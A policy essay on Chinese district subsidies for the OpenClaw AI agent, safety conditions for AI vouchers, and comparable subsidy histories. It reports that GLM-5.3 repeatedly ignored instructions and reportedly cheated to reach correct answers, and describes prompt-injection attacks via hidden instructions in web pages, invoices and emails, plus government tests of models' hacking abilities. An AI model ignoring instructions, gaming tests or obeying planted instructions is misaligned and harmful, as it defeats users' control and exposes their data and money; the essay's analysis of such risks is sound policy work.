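| Largest sum | 10 million yuan | 5 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
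| What earns it | Being chosen for investment as a young one-person company | A technical advance, such as a robot, made with tools like OpenClaw | Selection as an eligible project |
| Money for installation | A subsidy for platforms that install OpenClaw free, with no sum given | A platform's full cost, up to 1 million yuan | No sum reported |
| Money for use in firms | Up to 40% of a project, to 2 million yuan a year | 20% of purchases in selected demonstration projects, to 2 million yuan | Compute vouchers and data subsidies |
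| Safety clause | None for the agent | Minimum access rights, no sensitive directories, regular attack drills | None in Xinhua's or Jiemian News' account |

Longgang's draft offers the 10 million yuan as an equity investment, though some news reports described it as a grant. The 40% voucher for "digital employees" would probably have reached more firms. It would have covered systems a firm built itself as well as those it bought, so officials would have had to check the firm's own account of its costs.

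Under Longgang's draft, the combined payments for a project might also have exceeded its cost. A project costing 2 million yuan could receive 800,000 from the voucher, 600,000 from an award for demonstration projects and 1 million from a separate grant for showcase uses, a total of 2.4 million. The draft's only rule against double payment is in the clause on competition prizes. Officials would probably have applied it to all the payments, but the text doesn't clearly require that.

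Wuxi's safety clause was the most specific of the three. Cloud companies that offered OpenClaw had to give it only the access it needed and keep it out of directories with sensitive data. This would have limited the damage from a hijacked agent, but the rule applied to cloud hosts, so it wouldn't have protected a factory that installed OpenClaw on its own computer. It also wouldn't have stopped an agent with permission to read a manager's email from forwarding it to a stranger. Xinhua's summary mentions no inspection or penalty. Wuxi also required a certificate of compatibility with domestic technology, but that doesn't show that an agent is safe.

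Changshu proposed to support companies that certify the security of OpenClaw add-ons. Certification was needed, since *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26% of the add-ons volunteers had written for agents. But the certifiers' support would have depended partly on how much certifying they did in a year, which would have given them a reason to work fast and reject few applicants. Longgang offered up to 2 million yuan for work that included writing new add-ons, subject to official approval, but set no security test for the add-ons.

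### Paying for running agents

The warnings describe a tool with wide access and weak defences. By default, outsiders could reach many installations over the internet without a password. The agent could follow instructions hidden in a web page as if its user had given them. Login details were sometimes stored on the machine in readable form, where an intruder could take them. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* warned that the agent could also misunderstand its user and delete emails or business records.

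Users can reduce these risks by following the March guidelines, which call for installing OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated part of a computer, without administrator rights and away from sensitive personal data. These precautions take time, and a subsidy based on the number of installations doesn't pay for it.

Suppose a district pays a platform 100 yuan for each installation. An engineer who accepts the default settings might take 20 minutes for each, finishing 24 in an eight-hour day and earning the platform 2,400 yuan. An engineer who isolates the agent and limits its accounts might take two hours for each, finishing four and earning the platform 400 yuan. Wuxi's offer to cover a platform's full cost, up to 1 million yuan, is better in this respect because careful work costs the platform nothing extra below that limit.

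Cheng argues that districts were starting to compete to host the most running agents, rather than the most firms and employees. This describes where the competition was heading more than the rules at the time, since none of the three packages is known to have offered a fixed sum for each running agent. Paying per running agent would be a poor policy because firms could profit from idle ones. A Chinese commentator quoted in Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) put the cost of a cloud server at 50 to 200 yuan a month and a cheap model at 30 to 80, barely enough to keep an agent running. At the low end, an idle agent costs 80 yuan a month. If a city paid 300 yuan a month for each running agent, a firm with 1,000 idle agents would make 220,000 yuan a month.

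Such a payment would also penalise cautious firms. A firm that read the emergency centre's alert on 10 March and switched off its agents while it checked the settings would lose its subsidy until it switched them back on.

Publicly funded installation could have made users safer, though. Engineers were charging 500 yuan to install OpenClaw at people's homes and offices, and the Shanghai university warned that an untrustworthy installer could plant malicious software or steal access keys. A free service centre with vetted staff and a compulsory safety checklist would have been safer, but Longgang's draft, which proposed the centres, did not include the checklist.

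### What happened next

It is unclear whether any of the six districts adopted its draft, changed it after consultation or paid any money under it. Longgang's draft was to apply for three years, starting on a date in 2026 that the district left blank.

The OpenClaw craze didn't last long. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that weekly downloads from one main software library peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and were back to their pre-craze level by the end of August. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, says interest fell because the software was hard to use and tokens were expensive. According to 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026), users also had easier agents to choose from by then, because nearly every AI company had made one.

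Attackers tricked agents into uploading financial information, and other agents deleted emails and code. People who had paid for installation began paying for removal or for help recovering deleted files (Taipei Times, 2026). None of these accounts links an incident to a subsidised installation.

Version 2.0 came out on 31 August, almost six months after Longgang's draft. According to the article that reports the fall in downloads, the developers put their greatest effort into security. For example, the agent now asks for passwords and keys through a masked prompt, which keeps them out of the chat record. The new version is also much easier to install, for careless users as well as careful ones.

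Steinberger's team couldn't fix everything by changing the software's settings. An October study, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email, ...* (2026), examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 confirmed reports on GitHub, where developers share OpenClaw's code. It found 521 instances of security weakness, which clustered around access control, exposed data, injected instructions and unsafe execution of commands. Because users chose what to post, these reports can't show how common each problem is, but they suggest that the problems came from the way agents combine access, memory and outside content. The study recommends building protection into the agent instead of relying on advice to users.

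Support for one-person companies continued after interest in OpenClaw faded. Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) reports that communities for these companies grew from about 90 in March to more than 800 by the end of August. Undated measures from Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, include OpenClaw installation as part of a package with free trials of up to three months (Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*). Much of Longgang's draft named OpenClaw, whereas a district that had written its rules for a type of tool could have kept them unchanged.

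### Did the subsidies feed the craze?

The subsidies can't have started the surge of interest in OpenClaw, because it began in January and the queue at Tencent formed the day before Longgang published its draft. Downloads peaked about a week after the first drafts, which were still open for public comment, so there had hardly been time for anyone to receive money under them. Cloud companies had a stronger motive to promote OpenClaw, because every user needed a model and many rented a server.

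The drafts may still have made OpenClaw look officially approved, and some people may have installed it hoping for a subsidy later. If so, the effect doesn't seem to have lasted. China reportedly had more OpenClaw users than the United States in March, but by September the United States had more installations. If subsidies had kept people using the tool, China's numbers should have held up better. This is a weak test because only a few districts made offers and Chinese users had good local alternatives.

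The craze more likely led to the subsidies. The product was fashionable and fitted AI Plus, and officials in neighbouring areas were already copying one another.

### Support early or wait?

The case for early support is that people learn about a technology by using it. Zhang Xiaohong, Communist Party secretary of Soochow University, told Baptista that student contests to build one-person companies were teaching practical AI skills (*Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*). Someone who struggled with OpenClaw in March may well have been better at using another agent by September. Early users also find faults and sometimes fix them. OpenClaw 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, although nothing suggests that subsidies brought them in.

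Officials can find a common fault with fewer users than a mass subsidy would bring. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 3,000 users would have a 95% chance of revealing it and would harm about three people. A rollout to 300,000 would raise that chance to nearly 100% but harm about 300. The larger number of users helps only to reveal much rarer faults, or attacks that criminals don't attempt until there are enough potential victims. Officials also won't learn about faults from a trial if users don't report them for fear of losing their subsidy.

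The argument that wider use helps find faults was weak in OpenClaw's case, because researchers had already found over 100. More installations would mostly have spread faults that the developers needed time to fix.

Waiting for a safer version also costs money. Suppose an agent saves a small firm 500 yuan a month, and a serious incident would cost the firm 50,000 yuan. Waiting six months gives up 3,000 yuan in savings, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an incident in that time is above 6%. Nobody measured that chance for OpenClaw. It was presumably very low for an agent that summarised public web pages on a spare computer, and much higher for one with the default settings and access to the company's accounts. The city should also count any loss to the firm's customers.

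The stronger objection to early support is that nobody was clearly responsible when something went wrong. One group wrote the agent, a second company supplied the model, a third might host it, strangers wrote the add-ons, and someone else installed it. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation for the project didn't appear until July. Longgang's draft didn't say who would compensate a customer whose records an agent had leaked. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wanted the platforms that offered such agents to assess their risks. The platforms were a sensible choice because they had engineers and were earning money from the craze.

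Limited trials would therefore have been reasonable in March 2026, but a subsidy for installing OpenClaw in any firm that wanted it was premature.

### A readiness test

Officials could have answered most of these questions in a few days by reading the public warnings and asking the suppliers:

1. **Is the system reasonably safe for a user who changes none of the settings?** OpenClaw wasn't, according to the national emergency centre. Small firms are the least likely to change the settings and the ones a voucher is meant to reach.

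2. **Can a firm follow the official safety advice and still use the system for the subsidised purpose?** The March guidelines told individuals to keep OpenClaw off everyday work computers and away from sensitive personal data. An agent under those limits could research hat designs, but it couldn't do much of a payroll clerk's job.

3. **Does a named organisation have to fix faults and answer for damage?** A cloud host could take this on by contract even when volunteers write the software. In March, a district could have limited its money to hosts that did.

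4. **Has someone independent tested the version that people will install?** OpenClaw's developers released 106 stable versions in 230 days, or one about every two days. A test that took a month would have described software some 14 versions out of date, so the tester would also have to recheck important changes. A state research institute planned to start trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Longgang could have made its payments wait for the results.

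5. **Do the first users keep paying for it?** In March it was too early to tell. By the summer, most of the excitement had gone.

A "no" to any of the first three questions rules out a general subsidy. An out-of-date test or uncertain demand is less serious, and a city could respond with smaller payments and an early review date.

A system that isn't ready can still deserve public money. A district could pay for a few hundred isolated installations of an agent, all using invented customer records. It could also reward users for every fault they report and fund the repairs. It should pay participants the same amount whether or not they keep the agent running, so they don't lose money by switching it off when something looks wrong.

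## Making safety a condition of payment

A district that subsidises a system still has to give the supplier a reason to keep it safe. The buyer won't give the supplier enough reason, because much of the harm falls on other people. The district can attach conditions to the subsidy, ranging from signing a form to repaying the money years later.

| Condition | What it catches | How a supplier can get round it |
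|---|---|---|
| Signed pledge | Firms unwilling to put a false promise in writing | Sign without checking anything |
| Registration | Services the regulator has never examined | Register one service and sell another |
| Test before payment | Faults that the test covers and that exist on the day | Build for the test, or submit a safer version than customers get |
| Payment held back until the system has run safely | Faults that appear in use within the period | Hide incidents, or barely run the system until the money arrives |
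| Incident reporting | Faults that recur from one buyer to the next | Describe a leak as maintenance |
| Clawback | Serious breaches that come to light late | Close the company |

A pledge like the one Shanghai asks for places no burden on an honest firm, and it may be the only paperwork worth requiring for a refund of a few thousand yuan. It gives the city grounds to recover the money if the promise turns out to be false, but a firm that never looked for faults can sign it in good faith.

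Holding money back looks stronger than a test, because it depends on what happened in real use. For rare harms it is often weaker. Suppose a supplier stands to receive 100,000 yuan, of which the city keeps 40,000 for a year. Proper access controls would cost the supplier 15,000 and cut the chance of a known leak in that year from 10% to 2%. If the supplier thinks only of the subsidy, a precaution pays when

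cost < (fall in the chance of losing the money) × (money at stake)

Here the right-hand side is 0.08 × 40,000 = 3,200 yuan, so the supplier skips the controls. Even if the city held back the whole 100,000, the figure would be only 8,000, still less than the 15,000 the controls cost. If a test before payment finds missing controls four times out of five, a supplier that leaves them out has an 80% chance of losing 100,000 yuan, so the controls are clearly worth 15,000. Holding money back works better for faults that show up every week, such as an assistant that quotes customers the wrong price, and for faults that nobody thought to test for.

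Making payment conditional on safety also gives suppliers a reason to hide incidents. If reporting a leak costs a supplier 40,000 yuan and the city discovers only 30% of hidden leaks, the penalty for hiding one must exceed about 133,000 yuan (40,000 ÷ 0.3) to make reporting less costly on average. A simpler rule would let a supplier keep the money if it reports an incident within a few days and repairs the fault, so that it loses the money only for concealment. This weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, so the city would need to rely on tests for that.

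Chinese vouchers mostly refund the buyer, but safety failures are often the supplier's fault. If a supplier leaves an interface open and a factory's records leak, clawing back the factory's refund punishes the victim. The supplier should therefore also sign the refund claim and agree that the city can recover the money from the supplier.

All six conditions bind only firms that want the subsidy. A rule that binds every firm is more effective where the possible harm is severe, as China's compulsory battery-fire standard was for cars.

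### What Chinese rules already require

Subsidy programmes in China can build on an existing registration system for generative AI. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had registered with the national internet regulator, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call a registered model had gone through a separate procedure with local offices. Applications already online must display the name and number of the model they use, so a voucher office can check the registration details in a claim in minutes.

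The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, show what models have been tested for at registration. They list 31 risks in training data and model output. A developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. Most of the risks concern banned content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Two cover answers that are too inaccurate or unreliable for demanding uses such as medicine.

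Other rules apply after launch. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) explains that providers have had to protect personal information since August 2023, and that AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels since September 2025. It also reports that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts by early September. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms minors.

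A separate cybersecurity grading scheme covers ordinary security weaknesses, such as poor passwords and missing logs. Operators rank each system by how much damage an attack on it would do, and higher-ranked systems face stricter requirements and outside testing.

Together these rules deal better with what a public chatbot might publish than with what a private system might do. The duty to register applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so it doesn't cover a camera that looks for faulty parts or an all-in-one machine that only an office's own staff use. Suppose a factory buys an agent that pays its suppliers' invoices. The underlying model is registered, and the factory's network has its grade. A criminal sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the bank account, and the agent follows it. The factory loses the money even though nobody has published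 anything unlawful or guessed a password. Similarly, an answer that gives the wrong drug dose can be lawful and still hurt the patient.

Wuxi's draft rule for OpenClaw aimed to address this gap by limiting the files a hosted agent could open. Few of the other voucher and grant rules described so far address it.

### The police inspections of 2026

On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results of that year's local police inspections of registered AI models and services. IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) gives the fullest account. More than 60% of the firms inspected had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had not carried out cybersecurity grading and had no certificates for it.

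Inspectors also found faults that an attacker could use directly. Some interfaces didn't check who was calling them or limit the number of calls, so outsiders could use the model, and users with few permissions could carry out sensitive operations. Some models could be made to reveal personal information, access keys or internal passwords. One leading developer relied entirely on outside suppliers to vet and train its data labellers, and knew nothing about the vetting or the training. Some firms' privacy notices didn't match what their products did.

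These figures are less informative than they look. In *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, Faisal (2026) points out that the bureau didn't say how many companies it had checked, named none of them and announced no penalties. Two hundred services would be about 9% of the 2,200 on the two registers, but the failure rate among those inspected could be far higher. The police may have picked firms they already suspected, and a "problem" with training data could mean anything from a missing record to stolen files.

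The bulletin also doesn't say whether any of the firms had received a subsidy, so it isn't evidence that subsidies made AI less safe. But it bears on a common subsidy rule, under which cities accept only registered models, because the inspected services were supposed to be registered and many had serious faults. The bureau calls registration an entry procedure and "not proof of security". Many companies that build products on another developer's model had assumed that the developer's registration covered them, but the bureau rejected this, because a company that serves the public has to register and pass a security assessment of its own.

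IT之家 reports that firms commonly buy security equipment and don't use it, or write security policies and don't follow them. The bureau describes this as the most widespread false appearance of compliance, and a grant for security tools could easily produce more of it. The bureau's remedy is to demand proof that a firm has carried out its policy, and to treat an unproven policy as a possible sign of bad management. A subsidy office could do the same on a small scale by ignoring the policy document and asking to see the log of the last ten people whose access the firm removed when they changed jobs.

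The police have more powers than a subsidy office. Under the ministry's inspection rules, in force since 1 October, they can order repairs, send warning letters and impose penalties, and police at city level or above can arrange remote tests that try to break into a system. Before paying a large claim, a city could ask its own police whether the firm has an outstanding repair order. This would cost almost nothing, and the rules already call for departments to share information and avoid inspecting the same firm twice.

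### Tests of the models themselves

Buyers can learn little about safety from what Chinese developers publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by the day of release. Companies may have run tests privately, and the count includes years when few developers anywhere published such results. Even so, a city that required published results at launch would currently exclude nearly every model on the market, so it would have to arrange the tests itself or give developers time to comply.

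Foreign governments have tested some of the leading models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, examined a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports both favorable and unfavorable findings, which a subsidy office should consider separately because they concern different victims.

The good results mostly benefit the user. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office and planted hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. An attack of this kind would empty the factory's account in the invoice example. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models it tested (models that anyone can download), but not as long as the closed American ones.

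GLM-5.2's safety weaknesses mostly endanger people other than its users. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software without an openly criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. Because anyone can download the model, a determined user can remove its refusals altogether.

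UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar lack of restraint in Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

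Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was better at hacking but worse at following instructions. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) covers the same tests in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The ignored instructions are probably the bigger worry for a firm with a voucher, because an accountant who tells an agent to leave last year's records alone needs it to comply.

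CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI. NIST's page for it under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists helping to ensure American dominance of international standards among its duties. Its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is therefore easier to believe than its criticism, although the refusal test is simple enough for others to repeat. CAISI also ran the downloaded model on its own servers, while a Chinese firm that uses Z.ai's online service might get extra filters or different settings.

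At least one Chinese developer has taken steps to prevent misuse. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive attack features to vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests.

A certificate required for a subsidy should name the version it covers and lapse when the supplier changes that version. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and NIST gives 14 August as the release date of GLM-5.3, so the result described the company's latest model for about five weeks. The city also has to test the product that the buyer will install, because a test of the model alone would have missed many of the faults the Chinese police found. Unguarded interfaces and exposed keys usually come from the software around the model.

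Even then, a test can miss problems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report also argues for building an American alternative, but the warning would apply to a model from any country.

### Certified software for American doctors

The United States has already run a huge subsidy that paid only for certified software. Congress set it up in 2009 to move doctors and hospitals from paper to electronic health records. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) calls it a programme of "carrots and sticks". Doctors could receive up to $44,000 each over several years through Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, if they used a certified product and showed "meaningful use",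 for example by recording prescriptions in it. Medicare later reduced payments to those who did not meet these requirements.

The government paid out more than $35 billion, and the subsidy clearly succeeded in getting software into hospitals. The share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, according to the federal health-technology office. Some of that rise would have happened anyway. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals eligible for the money with types of hospital that weren't. Adoption sped up in both groups, but by about eight percentage points a year more in the eligible group.

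Certification worked less well. A developer had to declare that its product met the government's criteria and then pass a test by an accredited, independent body. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest suppliers, agreed to pay $155 million, together with three of its founders and three other employees, to settle claims that it had cheated. The software was supposed to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. According to prosecutors, the company instead typed in the 16 codes that the test required (Justice Department, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*).

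They also alleged that the software didn't accurately log what users had done, and that in some situations it failed to record scan orders reliably or to check for dangerous drug combinations. The criteria required that doctors be able to move their patients' data to a competitor easily, but the software allegedly made this difficult. The company had also allegedly paid some customers to promote the product. It settled without any finding of liability, so these remained allegations.

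Stanley Nachimson, a health-technology consultant quoted in RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, compared the case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Both companies faced a real test run by an outsider, and both knew in advance what it would contain. Using an independent tester protects against bias toward the supplier, but it doesn't help if the supplier can prepare the answers.

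Doctors had claimed the payments, but the government recovered the money from the supplier, eClinicalWorks. It argued that the company had caused the doctors' claims to be false. Doctors who had bought the software in good faith would have been a much worse target, and there were far more of them.

The government also learned of the fraud from an individual, Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. He sued under a law that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. He received about $30 million, or 19% of the settlement. Shenzhen's public notice period also invites people to speak up, but a share of the recovered money would give a supplier's engineer a much stronger reason to risk their job.

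The settlement imposed conditions that would have been useful from the start. For five years, an outside organisation had to review the company's software quality controls and report to the government every six months. The company had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of them that customers could see. It also had to provide updated versions for free and let customers move their data to another supplier without penalty. That last term is worth copying in any AI subsidy, because a buyer who can't switch suppliers has little power to insist on repairs.

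### Were patients safer?

Electronic records can increase or reduce deaths, as studies of two children's hospitals show. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied children transferred to a hospital in Pittsburgh for specialised care. The death rate rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after doctors began entering orders on a computer. Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010) found that deaths fell by 20% at a children's hospital at Stanford after it installed such a system.

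Each study compared a single hospital before and after it installed its system, so other changes at the same time may have affected the results. Both hospitals also installed their systems before the 2009 programme began. Still, the contrast between the results suggests that they depend a lot on how a hospital fits the software into its work. In Pittsburgh, for instance, staff could no longer enter orders before a sick child arrived.

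Safety also seems to depend on how long a system has been in use. In *Electronic Health Records Associated with Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature*, Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) followed Medicare patients across many hospitals. Hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates at first and lower ones as the systems matured. If AI systems follow the same path, a subsidy office most needs incident reports in the first year after installation, which is also when a supplier would most like to be paid and end its involvement.

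*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful evidence for a test designer. It uses results from a test in which hospital staff enter orders, some of them dangerous, for invented patients into the system their hospital uses. The systems warned about 54% of the potentially harmful orders in 2009 and about 66% in 2018. They got safer during the subsidy years, though the study doesn't show that the subsidy was the cause. About a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning, nearly a decade into a programme that paid only for certified products. Hospitals configure their systems differently, and certifying a product can't detect whether somebody has switched the warnings off at a particular hospital.

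### Would tests keep out small suppliers?

A test costs about the same whatever the size of the supplier. At a hypothetical price of 50,000 yuan, it would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of 500,000 yuan, but 0.1% for a company with sales of 50 million. Without measures to offset this, a compulsory test would favour big suppliers, including some whose main strength is their connections with officials.

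The city can pay for the test. At 50,000 yuan each, 500 tests would cost 25 million yuan, or 2.5% of Shanghai's 1-billion-yuan voucher budget. Paying for them would also correct some of the bias against spending on protection, since Shanghai's compute voucher doesn't cover security services. The city should choose the laboratory and pay it a flat fee. A supplier that fails could get one free retest and pay for any more, which would stop it from using the laboratory for debugging.

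Most products don't need the full test. A program that suggests hat designs and holds no customer records could qualify with a registered model and a pledge. A payroll agent should pass an attack test first. For a system that advises on medicine or controls machinery, the city should also hold back part of the payment and require incident reports. Suppliers that build on an already tested component could submit only their own part, as long as the laboratory also checks how the parts connect.

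A cheap, trusted test might even help newcomers. A start-up that beat a famous competitor could show its public result to the state offices that bought DeepSeek machines from suppliers they already knew. Every city would have to accept the same result, though, because a small firm that had to pass 30 local versions of the test would be worse off than with no test.

### Would tests become another box to tick?

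More evidence supports this objection. Chinese firms bought security equipment they didn't use, and an American supplier allegedly built its software around 16 known answers. In both cases, the paperwork appeared to satisfy the requirement.

The fault at eClinicalWorks was fairly specific, however, and a tester could easily have caught it. Suppose the full database held 10,000 drug codes (again an invented figure) and the software contained only the 16 used in the test. A tester who picked a single code at random would have had a 99.84% chance of exposing the fault. A much longer test with published questions would have missed it. Making a test unpredictable therefore matters more than making it difficult, and it takes little extra work.

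AI suppliers can game tests in subtler ways. New test questions each year stop them from training a model on the old ones, but they can still tighten a product's permissions for the laboratory and loosen them for customers, who dislike being asked for approval. To catch this, the tester has to visit some randomly chosen buyers without warning and try the same attacks on the installed system, much as the hospital test did with its invented patients.

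Some box-ticking will remain, since a supplier may do exactly what the test requires and ignore every other danger. This is the multitasking problem again, except that both the rewarded work and the neglected work are now security work. That is a reason to keep a reward for outsiders who find faults the test doesn't cover, and to add those faults to the next round, but it is a weak reason to have no test. Even the supplier that typed in 16 codes had to build something, which a pledge wouldn't have required.

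## Judging whether the subsidy worked

A city can waste its money even if it tests every product and catches every firm that cheats, because the firms it paid might have bought AI anyway or might stop using it once the payments end. An evaluator therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the subsidy.

Electric cars, industrial robots and facial recognition all spread quickly in China with public support. It is harder to establish how much the support added to their spread, and whether products that satisfied their buyers were also good for everyone else they affected.

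### Electric cars after 2022

The national subsidy for buying an electric car ended on 31 December 2022. Caixin Global's *China to Cut New-Energy Vehicle Subsidies by 30% in 2022* (2022) puts the total paid between 2009 and the start of 2022 at nearly 150 billion yuan. The government had paid about 33 billion of this by the end of 2015, so it spent more than three-quarters of the money later, when electric cars were already getting cheaper and better.

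Sales kept growing after the subsidy ended. The industry association estimated sales of 6.7 million electric vehicles in 2022, counting plug-in hybrids, according to China Daily's *Tax incentive extension to continue spurring China's NEV growth*. Gasgoo's *China's 2025 auto market hits new highs in both annual sales, output* reports 16.49 million for 2025, which EVMagz explains includes exports. Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) reports exports of 2.6 million in 2025, which leaves about 13.9 million vehicles sold in China, more than twice the 2022 total.

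But buyers still received government help after the subsidy expired. Weeks later, an industry ministry spokesperson said that several ministries were preparing further support through purchase tax and licensing, according to Yicai Global's *China to Work on Follow-Up Policy to Expired NEV Purchase Subsidies*. Electric cars stayed fully exempt from purchase tax until the end of 2025. The government also paid people to trade in old vehicles, and Caixin Global's *China's Auto Industry Braces for a Bumpy 2026* (2026) attributes most of the market's growth in 2025 to those payments. Caixin Global's *China Auto Sales Hit Record 34 Million in 2025* (2026) credits the trade-in policy with more than 11.5 million vehicle sales, though some of those buyers would surely have replaced their cars anyway.

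A better test came in 2026, when the government halved the tax exemption and made the trade-in payment proportional to the vehicle's price (Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, *Global EV sales reach 20.7 million units in 2025, growing by 20%*). From January to October, companies sold 14.41 million electric vehicles, 11.3% more than a year earlier, and exported 4.61 million of them (唐, 2026, *前10月新能源汽车出口461．2万辆*). Exports had risen by about 130%, so sales within China must have fallen by roughly 10%, from about 10.9 million to 9.8 million.

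This decline doesn't measure the effect of the tax change either. Sales of all vehicles in China were already falling in November and December 2025, and some people may have bought early to get the full exemption. Petrol car sales also fell much more than electric car sales. Yicai Global's *China's Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026) reports that retail sales fell 14% from a year earlier for electric cars and 45% for petrol cars. Electric cars therefore reached a record 67.5% of the market even though fewer people bought them. An AI penetration rate could mislead in the same way if it rose because firms without AI had closed.

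The purchase subsidy probably increased sales most in its early years, when few people would have paid full price for an electric car. The payments were small by the end. Just Auto's *China to scrap NEV subsidies in 2023* lists payments of 13,000 to 18,000 yuan for a battery car in 2021, and a further 30% cut reduced the maximum to 12,600 yuan in 2022. Many of the last recipients would probably have bought the same car without the subsidy, although sales totals can't show how many.

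The result was mostly good for people other than the buyers, since electric cars give off no exhaust in the streets where they drive. An exception was the reward for denser batteries, which probably made fires somewhat more likely.

### Robots in factories

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Its president credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier.

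Factories also had their own reasons to automate. The federation expects a labor shortage to keep demand growing by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. Installations in 2025 rose by 44% in metal and machinery but by only 16% in electronics, so industry conditions mattered as well as national policy.

Chinese makers supplied 55% of the robots. Their installations rose by 15%, compared with 27% for foreign makers, which implies that the Chinese share had been about 58% a year earlier. Factories could evidently still choose a foreign robot when they preferred one, so the sales are better evidence of quality than they would be if officials had steered every order to a local firm.

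An installation count doesn't measure productivity, though, because it includes robots that stand idle. Branstetter's team found no clear productivity gain at Chinese listed companies even from subsidies for better equipment, although they didn't study robots separately. The count also omits the effect on workers. A welding robot may put nobody out of work if the factory couldn't find enough welders, but if it replaces welders, their losses don't appear in the factory's accounts.

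### Facial recognition

The evidence on facial recognition is stronger because researchers could compare companies that received different kinds of support. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether working for the police helped Chinese firms develop commercial products, such as facial-recognition systems for shops. A police contract brings a firm money and contacts, and can also give it surveillance video for training its models.

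To separate the effect of the video from that of the money, the researchers compared 387 firms whose first police contract came from a place with many new high-resolution cameras per resident to 532 firms whose first contract came from a place with few. The firms in the first group were bigger to begin with, so the researchers looked at how each firm's output changed after the contract.

Over three years, access to more video led to about 1.9 additional commercial programs per firm, an increase of 20.2% on the level before the contract. It also led to 2.9 additional programs for government use, an increase of 51.9%. Firms that got more video and firms that got less had shown no difference in trend before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the video caused the later gap. Beraja and colleagues also checked whether capital, reputation or local connections explained the result and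 found that they didn't.

The police therefore provided data that most firms couldn't have bought. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes such data as a subsidy. A computing voucher is less likely to give firms something they couldn't buy, since any firm with money can rent processors. A city might do better to prepare scarce public data for developers, as long as it removes personal details first.

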